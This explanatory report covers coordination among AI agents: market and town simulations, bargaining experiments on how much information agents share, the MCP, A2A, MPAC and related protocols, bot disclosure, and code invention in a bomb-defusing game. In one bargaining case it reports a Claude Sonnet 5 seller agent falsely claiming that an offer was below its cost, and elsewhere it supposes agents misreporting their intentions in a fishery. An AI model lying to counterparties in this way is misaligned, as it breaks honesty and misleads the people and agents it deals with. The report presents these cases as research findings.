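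Miscoordination is harder to find in this trial, because nobody calculated which deals would have benefited both sides. People represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Some of the extra deals may have been ones a weaker agent would have missed, but others may have taken goods or buyers from people with Haiku. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The two agents coordinated well, but the buyer's agent had too little information about him.

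### A town where wages and prices hardly moved

Anthropic's market consisted of one-off sales over a week. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates an ongoing economy in a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 100 AI agents. The agents worked, shopped and talked. Some also owned businesses and could set prices and pay wages. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks and used Qwen3.8-27B.

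The researchers compared runs in which tourists arrived at a low rate with runs in which they arrived 12 times as fast. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy runs. Because revenue is the number of businesses trading multiplied by their average takings, this increase splits into two factors:

4.62 ≈ 1.50 (more businesses trading) × 3.07 (more revenue at each).

Total wages were only 3% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they fell from 90% to 20% of revenue. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale, whether business was slow or busy.

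In another test, 20 randomly chosen agents received a cash gift and still held 96.7% of it nearly two weeks later. Regmi and colleagues compare this with human households, which typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, although studies of people often cover several months.

Flat wages may reflect a conflict of interest between owners and workers rather than a coordination failure. An owner who can find enough staff at the current wage has no reason to raise it, and keeps money that would otherwise go to workers. Unchanged prices are harder to explain this way, since owners with many more customers could presumably have charged more.

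More likely, the agents seldom considered the option. They set a price about 18 times in a typical run of 28,000 actions. They also kept inviting one another to talk although about 97% of invitations failed, mostly because of a limit on the number of conversations. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation itself makes prices somewhat sticky and that they did not separate this effect from the agents' behaviour. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift is full, but did not test this. The agents also had no outside principals, so the town provides little evidence of how agents instructed by real owners and workers would respond to a change in demand.

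### What bargaining agents should know about each other

To measure how much value agents fail to create, researchers need to know what each deal is worth to both sides. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) set these values themselves and varied how much of them ten language models could see. A person deciding alone can't lose by learning more, because they can ignore what they learn, but in bargaining the result also depends on what the other side knows.

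The largest losses came in a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer submitted one bid and each seller one ask, all at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask. In one condition, agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew the exact values and costs. The table shows the share of the maximum possible gains that the agents achieved.

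| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact information lowered the gains for nine of the ten models. It also lowered them by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points in all six tested pairings of different models. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers. If every pair that stood to gain had traded, the agents would have achieved over 99% of the possible gains. But sellers asked for more, buyers generally offered less, and many bids were below the asks.

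Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and its seller would accept anything above 20. If both name 50, they trade and each gains 30. Any price between 20 and 80 is an equilibrium if both name it, because a buyer who bids less or a seller who asks more loses the trade. The buyer prefers a low price and the seller a high one, as in the battle of the sexes. If each knows how much the other could concede, the buyer may bid 35 and the seller ask 65, and both get nothing. This is miscoordination, although it begins with a conflict over the price, because a seller who was sure of a bid of 50 would ask 50.

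The mistake was costly because the auction's rules did not let traders revise their prices. In a continuous double auction like those in the previous section, the buyer and seller could adjust their prices until they matched.

### Losses that better coordination cannot remove

Erdogan and colleagues also had pairs of agents exchange two kinds of goods, which shows a conflict of interest more clearly. In one set-up, agent A starts with three units of X and one of Y, and agent B starts with one of X and three of Y. A values a unit of X at 5 and a unit of Y at 95, while B values X at 55 and Y at 45. If they swap all three of A's X for all three of B's Y, A gains 3 × 95 − 3 × 5 = 270 and B gains 3 × 55 − 3 × 45 = 30. But B could offer only one Y for the three X, which would raise B's gain to 3 × 55 − 45 = 120 and reduce A's to 95 − 3 × 5 = 80. Both would still be better off than without a trade,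 but their total gain would fall from 300 to 200.

B is more likely to risk this offer if it knows how badly A wants Y. In markets where B had the better opportunity to make it, showing GPT-6 Sol agents exact values instead of rankings raised B's gain by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total and lowered A's by 22.5 points. The agents understood each other and reached a deal, but A loses because B is serving its own principal.

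More information can also help both sides. For example, when Claude Sonnet 5 agents saw exact values, their combined gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum, and both sides benefited. Good trades were harder to find with ten kinds of goods instead of two, and seeing exact values improved results for nine of the ten models. An agent needs information to find a good trade, but it can also use that information to demand a larger share.

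A third experiment had a buyer and a seller bargain over the price of a single item. Every deal between the same two agents creates the same total gain, so the price affects only who gets it. With a limit of four messages, GPT-5.1 agents agreed 70% of the time when they knew only that a profitable price existed, and 93.3% of the time when they knew the exact value and cost. But the deals became much less even. Erdogan and colleagues scored a price p by

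4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²,

where v is the buyer's value and c the seller's cost. An even split scores 1, and a deal that gives everything to one side scores 0. The average score of GPT-5.1's deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. If failed negotiations count as 0, the overall average fell from about 0.59 to 0.22, although more pairs reached a deal. A single score of this kind mixes failures to agree, which hurt both sides, with uneven deals, which hurt only one.

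Conflicting interests can also leave both sides with nothing. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6, but each knew only its own figure. The seller falsely claimed that an offer of 25 was below its cost. It then rejected a final offer of 26, which would have earned it 3.6.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and seller each know only their own value, and neither can be sure that a price acceptable to both exists, no voluntary trading rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade without outside subsidy. Each side has a reason to misstate its value, even with a shared vocabulary or an order of turns. Both sides lose when a worthwhile trade fails, as they do in miscoordination, but better coordination alone can't prevent all such losses.

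Erdogan and colleagues came closest to separating the two causes when they added a mediator to the exchange of goods. The mediator was another copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the two agents' combined gains. It proposed a trade, which went ahead only if both agents accepted. With exact values, the mediated pairs came close to the maximum. Agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with rankings than with exact values, for all four models tested. So there were good trades that both sides would accept, and the agents often missed them when they bargained for themselves.

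The mediator also changed the method of bargaining, so the comparison does not prove that self-interest caused the difference. Agents could only accept or refuse the mediator's proposal, so they could not hold out for more. A better test would keep the direct negotiation and the exact values, but tell both agents to maximise their combined gains. Any remaining losses could not come from a conflict of interest.

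## What protocols settle and what they leave open

In the bargaining experiments, researchers decided how agents could make offers and when a deal became binding. When agents from different companies meet on the open internet, the companies have to agree on such rules themselves, and they began writing them in 2024. The two best-known protocols standardise how agents exchange messages but mostly leave open which of several workable outcomes the agents should choose.

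### MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar or a customer database. To use a tool, the agent sends a request that names the tool and lists its inputs in a standard format. A July 2026 revision changed the format so that each request carries everything the server needs to know about the sender (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool needs something midway, such as the user's approval of a cost, it can reply with a request for input, and the agent then repeats its original request with the answer attached.

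Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent pass work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes its four main parts:

- An agent card is a file, normally at a fixed web address, that lists what an agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in.
- A task is a unit of work with its own identifier, history and current state.
- A message contains text, files or structured data.
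- An artifact is whatever the task produced.

A task can pause because the agent needs more input or a login, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The sender sees the other agent's card and the state of the task, but not that agent's plans, memory or underlying model.

### Two agents and one meeting room

Suppose Priya and Tom each want the same meeting room for an hour. It is free at 2:00 and 3:00. Both prefer 2:00, but either would rather have 3:00 than no room, so their problem has the same structure as the narrow bridge. Each leaves the booking to an agent.

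| Step | What the messages settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents look up the room through MCP | How to ask, and which times are free | Whether someone else is about to book |
| Both agents request 2:00 through MCP | Which room and time each agent wants | Which request the calendar accepts |
| Priya's agent reads the card of Tom's agent | How to reach it and what it can do | Whether it may give up Tom's first choice |
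| Priya's agent asks for 2:00 through A2A | Whether Tom's agent agrees, refuses or needs more input | Which of the two should give way |

At the second step, the outcome depends on the calendar's rule. If the calendar keeps the first booking, the faster agent gets 2:00. If any colleague can change an entry, the second booking may replace the first without either agent noticing.

Even if the agents talk first, they can follow both protocols correctly and still fail to book two separate hours, because Tom's agent may have sent the same request in the other direction. If both agents agree to give way, both try to book 3:00, and if both refuse, the original conflict remains. By default, an A2A sender also waits until the task ends or pauses, so two agents that ignore incoming requests while they wait will block each other, as in the dining philosophers problem.

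Any rule that treats the two agents differently, such as alphabetical order or a coin toss that both can see, would break the tie. Private random numbers, which helped some models spread across two servers, would separate the agents only half the time. A2A's messages could carry a tie-breaking rule, but A2A doesn't supply one, and agents from two companies may use different rules.

### Adoption and standards work

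The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has spread quickly. The MCP project counts nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at over 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year. Downloads include repeat installations, so they do not measure how many agents use the protocol.

Support for A2A is easier to find than actual use. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and describes several systems already in operation. For example, Huawei's phone assistant uses A2A to pass tasks to other companies' apps, and WeChat is among the first large apps to take part. But Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

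In August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The move could give companies more freedom to choose among AI providers, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation had 247 member organisations that month, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

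The US government's standards agency, NIST, also launched an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The aims do not include settling how agents should choose among outcomes.

### Announcing a plan before acting on it

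Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, argue that MCP and A2A both assume a single principal who controls every agent. For A2A this goes too far. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a standard for independent agents, possibly from different vendors, and Huawei and WeChat's owner are separate companies. But in each A2A task one agent asks and the other does the work, and the protocol has no standard message for reporting that two agents' plans clash. MPAC, a draft protocol with 21 message types, adds one. Priya's and Tom's agents would use it as follows:

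1. Each agent announces what it intends to do and which resources it will touch.
2. A coordinating program compares the announcements, finds that both include the room at 2:00, and sends both agents a conflict report.
3. Each agent accepts or disputes the report and can give its reasons.
4. If they cannot agree, one of them refers the conflict to an arbiter, who may be a person.
5. If nobody decides before a deadline, the coordinator blocks new bookings for that hour.

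Each booking also includes a fingerprint of the calendar as the agent last read it. If the calendar has changed since then, the coordinator rejects the booking, so neither agent can accidentally overwrite the other's.

MPAC determines who may settle a conflict but not how, so the arbiter still needs a rule or a coin flip. Blocking the disputed hour prevents a conflict over it, but can leave the room empty at 2:00, which is worse for Priya and Tom than either way of sharing the afternoon.

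Qian and colleagues timed three Claude agents as they reviewed connected parts of a program. Working one after another, as in a review that people coordinate, the agents took 132 seconds. With the MPAC protocol they took 27, and the time lost to waiting and rework fell from 69 seconds to 3. This is weak evidence for the protocol, because the researchers ran each version only once and only the MPAC agents worked in parallel. In the slower version, the agents spent 63 seconds thinking, which three agents could do in about 21 seconds in parallel, so most of the gain may have come from parallel work. A fairer test would let agents work in parallel without announcing their plans, and count the clashes.

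### Sharing what would change a decision

Agents that only exchange messages can pass a task back and forth indefinitely, each waiting for the other to confirm, as Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, point out. Their protocol has agents share not just their decisions but also how those decisions would change if conditions did. They call this second signal a sensitivity. For example, a wholesaler might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. Each round has up to four steps:

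1. An agent receives its neighbours' latest decisions and sensitivities.
2. It makes its own decision and states its own sensitivity. Both depend on its private limits and on a few coordination variables, such as a target stock level.
3. Software running alongside the agent combines the neighbours' sensitivities and updates the variables: θ_i(next) = θ_i(now) + Agg(s_j), where θ_i stands for agent i's variables and s_j for the sensitivity of each neighbour j. Agg can be a numerical formula or a language model that summarises text.
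4. If the group needs a single answer, such as a meeting time, the protocol takes the median of everyone's variables.

Chopra and colleagues first tested this in the Beer Game, a supply-chain exercise in which each firm sees only its own stock and its neighbour's orders. When customer demand suddenly doubled, agents that shared only decisions and reasons kept ordering too much and then too little for more than ten rounds. When they also shared sensitivities, orders settled in three or four rounds, and the total cost fell from $7,300 to $4,251. The swings resemble those in the guessing game, where players corrected an error without knowing how strongly the others would react, which is the information a sensitivity supplies. But the tests used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and newer models might swing less even without sensitivities.

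The protocol's developers also ran a fishery simulation, described in *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026). Six identical agents fished from one slowly growing stock for 35 rounds, each trying to maximise its own catch. Both groups overfished at first, reducing the stock from about 2,500 fish to fewer than 200.

| | Decisions and reasons only | With the Ripple Effect Protocol |
|---|---|---|
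| Final stock | 29 fish | 701 fish |
| Total catch | 3,454 fish | 4,480 fish |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

Without the protocol, most agents eventually fished less, but at different times, so while one held back, another took the fish. With it, they cut back at about the same time, and the stock recovered repeatedly. Even so, the final stock was only 28% of the original.

In an earlier version of the game in the 2025 paper, twelve agents fished for eight seasons, and the stock collapsed with or without the protocol. The protocol kept the stock above a critical level for only two more seasons. The same group designed the protocol, the game's settings and the comparison, so an independent replication would be valuable. The weaker condition, which the developers label "A2A", represents a style of communication. Real A2A messages could carry sensitivities as easily as reasons, so the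 result is not evidence against A2A itself.

Chopra and colleagues assume that agents report their sensitivities honestly. This is a strong assumption in a fishery, where a company gains if it persuades the others to hold back by promising restraint and then keeps fishing. In the room example, honest reports would break the tie if Tom's agent alone reported that it would move to 3:00 on request, but not if both agents did.

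The developers also hope to prevent crowding. *Levels of Agentic Coordination* (Chopra, 2025) describes an agent buying concert tickets that learns from contacts of contacts that a crowd is forming for Friday, and suggests Tuesday. But if every agent gets that signal, the crowd moves to Tuesday, much as the warned drivers all avoided the same road. Agents with different contacts would receive somewhat different signals, which might spread the agents out, but the fishery does not test this.

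### Asking a person

If the agents cannot agree on a time, they could ask Priya and Tom. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that lets agents find and contact people. Each person has a "human card" that lists their role, expertise, availability and contact channels. An agent contacts someone when its confidence in the next step is too low, when the step is irreversible, or when it has run too long without finishing. It can request permission, offer a choice, ask for missing information, or send a notice that needs no reply.

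Liang and colleagues illustrate the protocol with one simulated case, in which an engineer tells an agent which of two files to change and then approves a restart. They did not measure how often the protocol helps. The confidence condition may be unreliable in coordination problems, because an agent that is sure the other agent will give way has no reason to ask. If both agents do ask, Priya and Tom may both answer "2:00". The protocol has no step in which Priya and Tom learn each other's answers.

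### Telling people who is a machine

An A2A agent card, which the agent's owner can sign cryptographically, identifies the agent to other programs. A person dealing with the agent may never see the card, and some evidence suggests that telling people they are dealing with a bot would make them less cooperative. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, telling some participants the truth about their partner and misleading others. The bots drew more cooperation from people than human partners did, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing with a bot. Experiencing the bots' cooperative behaviour did not overcome participants' bias against them.

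The experiment is only indirect evidence about coordination because players in a prisoner's dilemma have opposed interests. Distrust could still cause similar harm in a stag hunt.

Later findings are mixed. People in the tangram groups were less willing to adopt wording they attributed to an AI agent, but drivers in the 2025 simulator study treated automated and human-driven cars alike. Hiding that a partner is an AI does not guarantee coordination either. Most people took the humanlike GPT-5 for a person, but they still did worse with it than with one another. In markets, expecting programs may even help, since bubbles were smaller among people who expected them.

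One argument for disclosure is that the bots' advantage in 2019 depended on misleading people about something they cared about. Another is that people who are not told what their partner is will guess, and their mistakes affect others too. In the GPT-5 experiment, 16% of those with a human partner did not think it was a person. If people cooperate less with partners they suspect are machines, they will also cooperate less with some humans.

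Disclosure can also help people predict what a partner will do if it includes more than the label "AI". Tom would benefit from knowing whom an agent acts for, whether it can change its user's plans, and how it breaks ties. But people can exploit a predictable agent, as they did when they took the road that the warned agents avoided. The case for disclosure seems stronger overall, but it rests more on honesty and accountability than on evidence that disclosure improves coordination. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would trust an identified agent more if they could also see its record.

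### When language models have to invent a code

Agents that lack a protocol could try to create one as they go. In *SANZARU* (Li, An and Du, 2026), three copies of a language model have to defuse a simulated bomb by cutting the right wires. An observer sees the bomb and can speak, but cannot hear. A reader has the manual but can communicate only by gesture. A cutter can reach the wires but cannot see. In the simplest puzzles, the observer describes the bomb aloud, the reader finds the right wire in the manual and signals it to the observer, and the observer tells the cutter. The reader has 42 hand symbols, none of which has a meaning until the team gives it one.

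Seven models played 1,512 games and won 49% of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash won 86% and Qwen 3.8 Flash won 20%. Most of the difficulty came from dividing the task. When one copy of GPT-5.6 Luna had all the information and could cut the wires itself, it solved 90% of the puzzles, while teams of three copies solved 41% of the same ones.

Some teams invented good codes, and many used one symbol for each wire. A GPT-5.6 Terra team spelled out three colours in Morse code, using 50 gestures in one message, although its members had never agreed to use Morse. Morse worked as a focal point because both copies already knew it and recognised the pattern. A yes-or-no code was safer but could be too slow, and one team ran out of rounds while testing one wire at a time.

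Li and colleagues attribute about 60% of the 771 losses to communication. In 74% of losses, an agent acted on a guess about what a symbol meant or passed the guess on as fact. In 67%, an agent relied on an ability a teammate lacked, for instance by naming a colour to the cutter, even though the instructions had told every agent about these limits. Language models sorted the losses into categories, and people checked mainly the disputed cases, so the percentages are approximate.

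Giving teams a procedure did not help. GPT-5.6 Luna won 40.7% of games without hints, but only 20.8% when the instructions listed who could reach whom and told everyone to wait until the observer had proposed a code. Teams cut fewer wrong wires but ran out of time about twice as often. However, the procedure wrongly stated that the cutter could only speak, when the cutter could also gesture to the observer. The result therefore shows that a bad protocol can be worse than none, but it does not show that prescribed protocols generally fail.

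Li and colleagues did not test the strongest models, and they turned off extended reasoning for three of the seven they did test. Qwen's success rate rose from 20% to 60% when it could reason without a limit. The experiment also had no human teams and no teams that mixed different models. Mixed teams might find Morse code less obvious.

### Standardise early or wait

Supporters of early standards worry about fragmentation. NIST warns that, without confidence in agents and their ability to work together, innovators may face a fragmented ecosystem and slow adoption. The number of custom links grows quickly as more companies connect. Linking every pair of 20 companies takes 190 links, whereas with one standard each company adapts its system once. Switching to a standard is also easier before all of a company's partners depend on an older method.

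Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, extend this argument from messages to markets. They distinguish economies of AI agents by whether people designed them or they grew unplanned, and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They expect that, without intervention, an unplanned economy will emerge with few barriers between it and the human one. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too many for people to supervise as they happen, so designers would need to build safeguards beforehand.

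One of the paper's proposals, which would help Priya and Tom, gives each user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for shared resources. Suppose both agents start with 100 credits. Having 2:00 instead of 3:00 is worth 20 credits to Priya and 30 to Tom, and Tom's agent wins the earlier hour for 25. Priya keeps 3:00 and all her credits. She would not swap with Tom, because she would give up 25 credits for an improvement worth 20 to her. Tom would not swap either, because he would get back 25 credits but lose something worth 30. The result passes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's envy test, which requires that nobody prefer another person's goods and remaining money to their own.

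Tomašev and colleagues also suggest limiting conversion between agents' currency and ordinary money. This could contain a crash among agents, much as a trading pause can interrupt a crash on an exchange. In some markets, agents might have to register, carry credentials and accept monitoring. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid better even with an equal budget, and that people without agents cannot bid. They also acknowledge that no company or government can set the barriers alone, because the connection between the agent and human economies depends on what everyone does.

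The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which rules work best. Ghumare writes that almost all guides to A2A from 2025, including his own, are now wrong in their details. MCP's July revision removed the protocol's opening exchange and forced some developers to rewrite their software. These changes would have been harder to make if regulators had made the 2025 versions compulsory. A poor standard can also outlast a better one, as the old data format did in part of the network of eight companies. And companies can agree on a protocol without being forced to, as IBM did in August 2025 when it merged its rival protocol into A2A.

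But conventions that emerge on their own are not necessarily good or neutral. The Llama agents' drift towards the letter M served no purpose, and the local rule at one road narrowing put outsiders at a disadvantage. The Sanzaru teams lost about half their games while trying to work out their own codes. Waiting for a convention to emerge also favours whoever already has the most users, since their habits are most likely to become the convention.

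The evidence supports early standards for message formats more than for rules about who gives way. Developers can replace a format gradually. An A2A agent can advertise an old and a new version side by side, and the Model Context Protocol project now promises at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. A rule for choosing among outcomes affects who wins, and a hasty one could do lasting harm. "First come, first served", for instance, would reward whoever owns the fastest agent. A more cautious step would be to let agents list on their cards the tie-breaking rules they accept, so that Priya's and Tom's agents could look for a shared rule before either tries to book.
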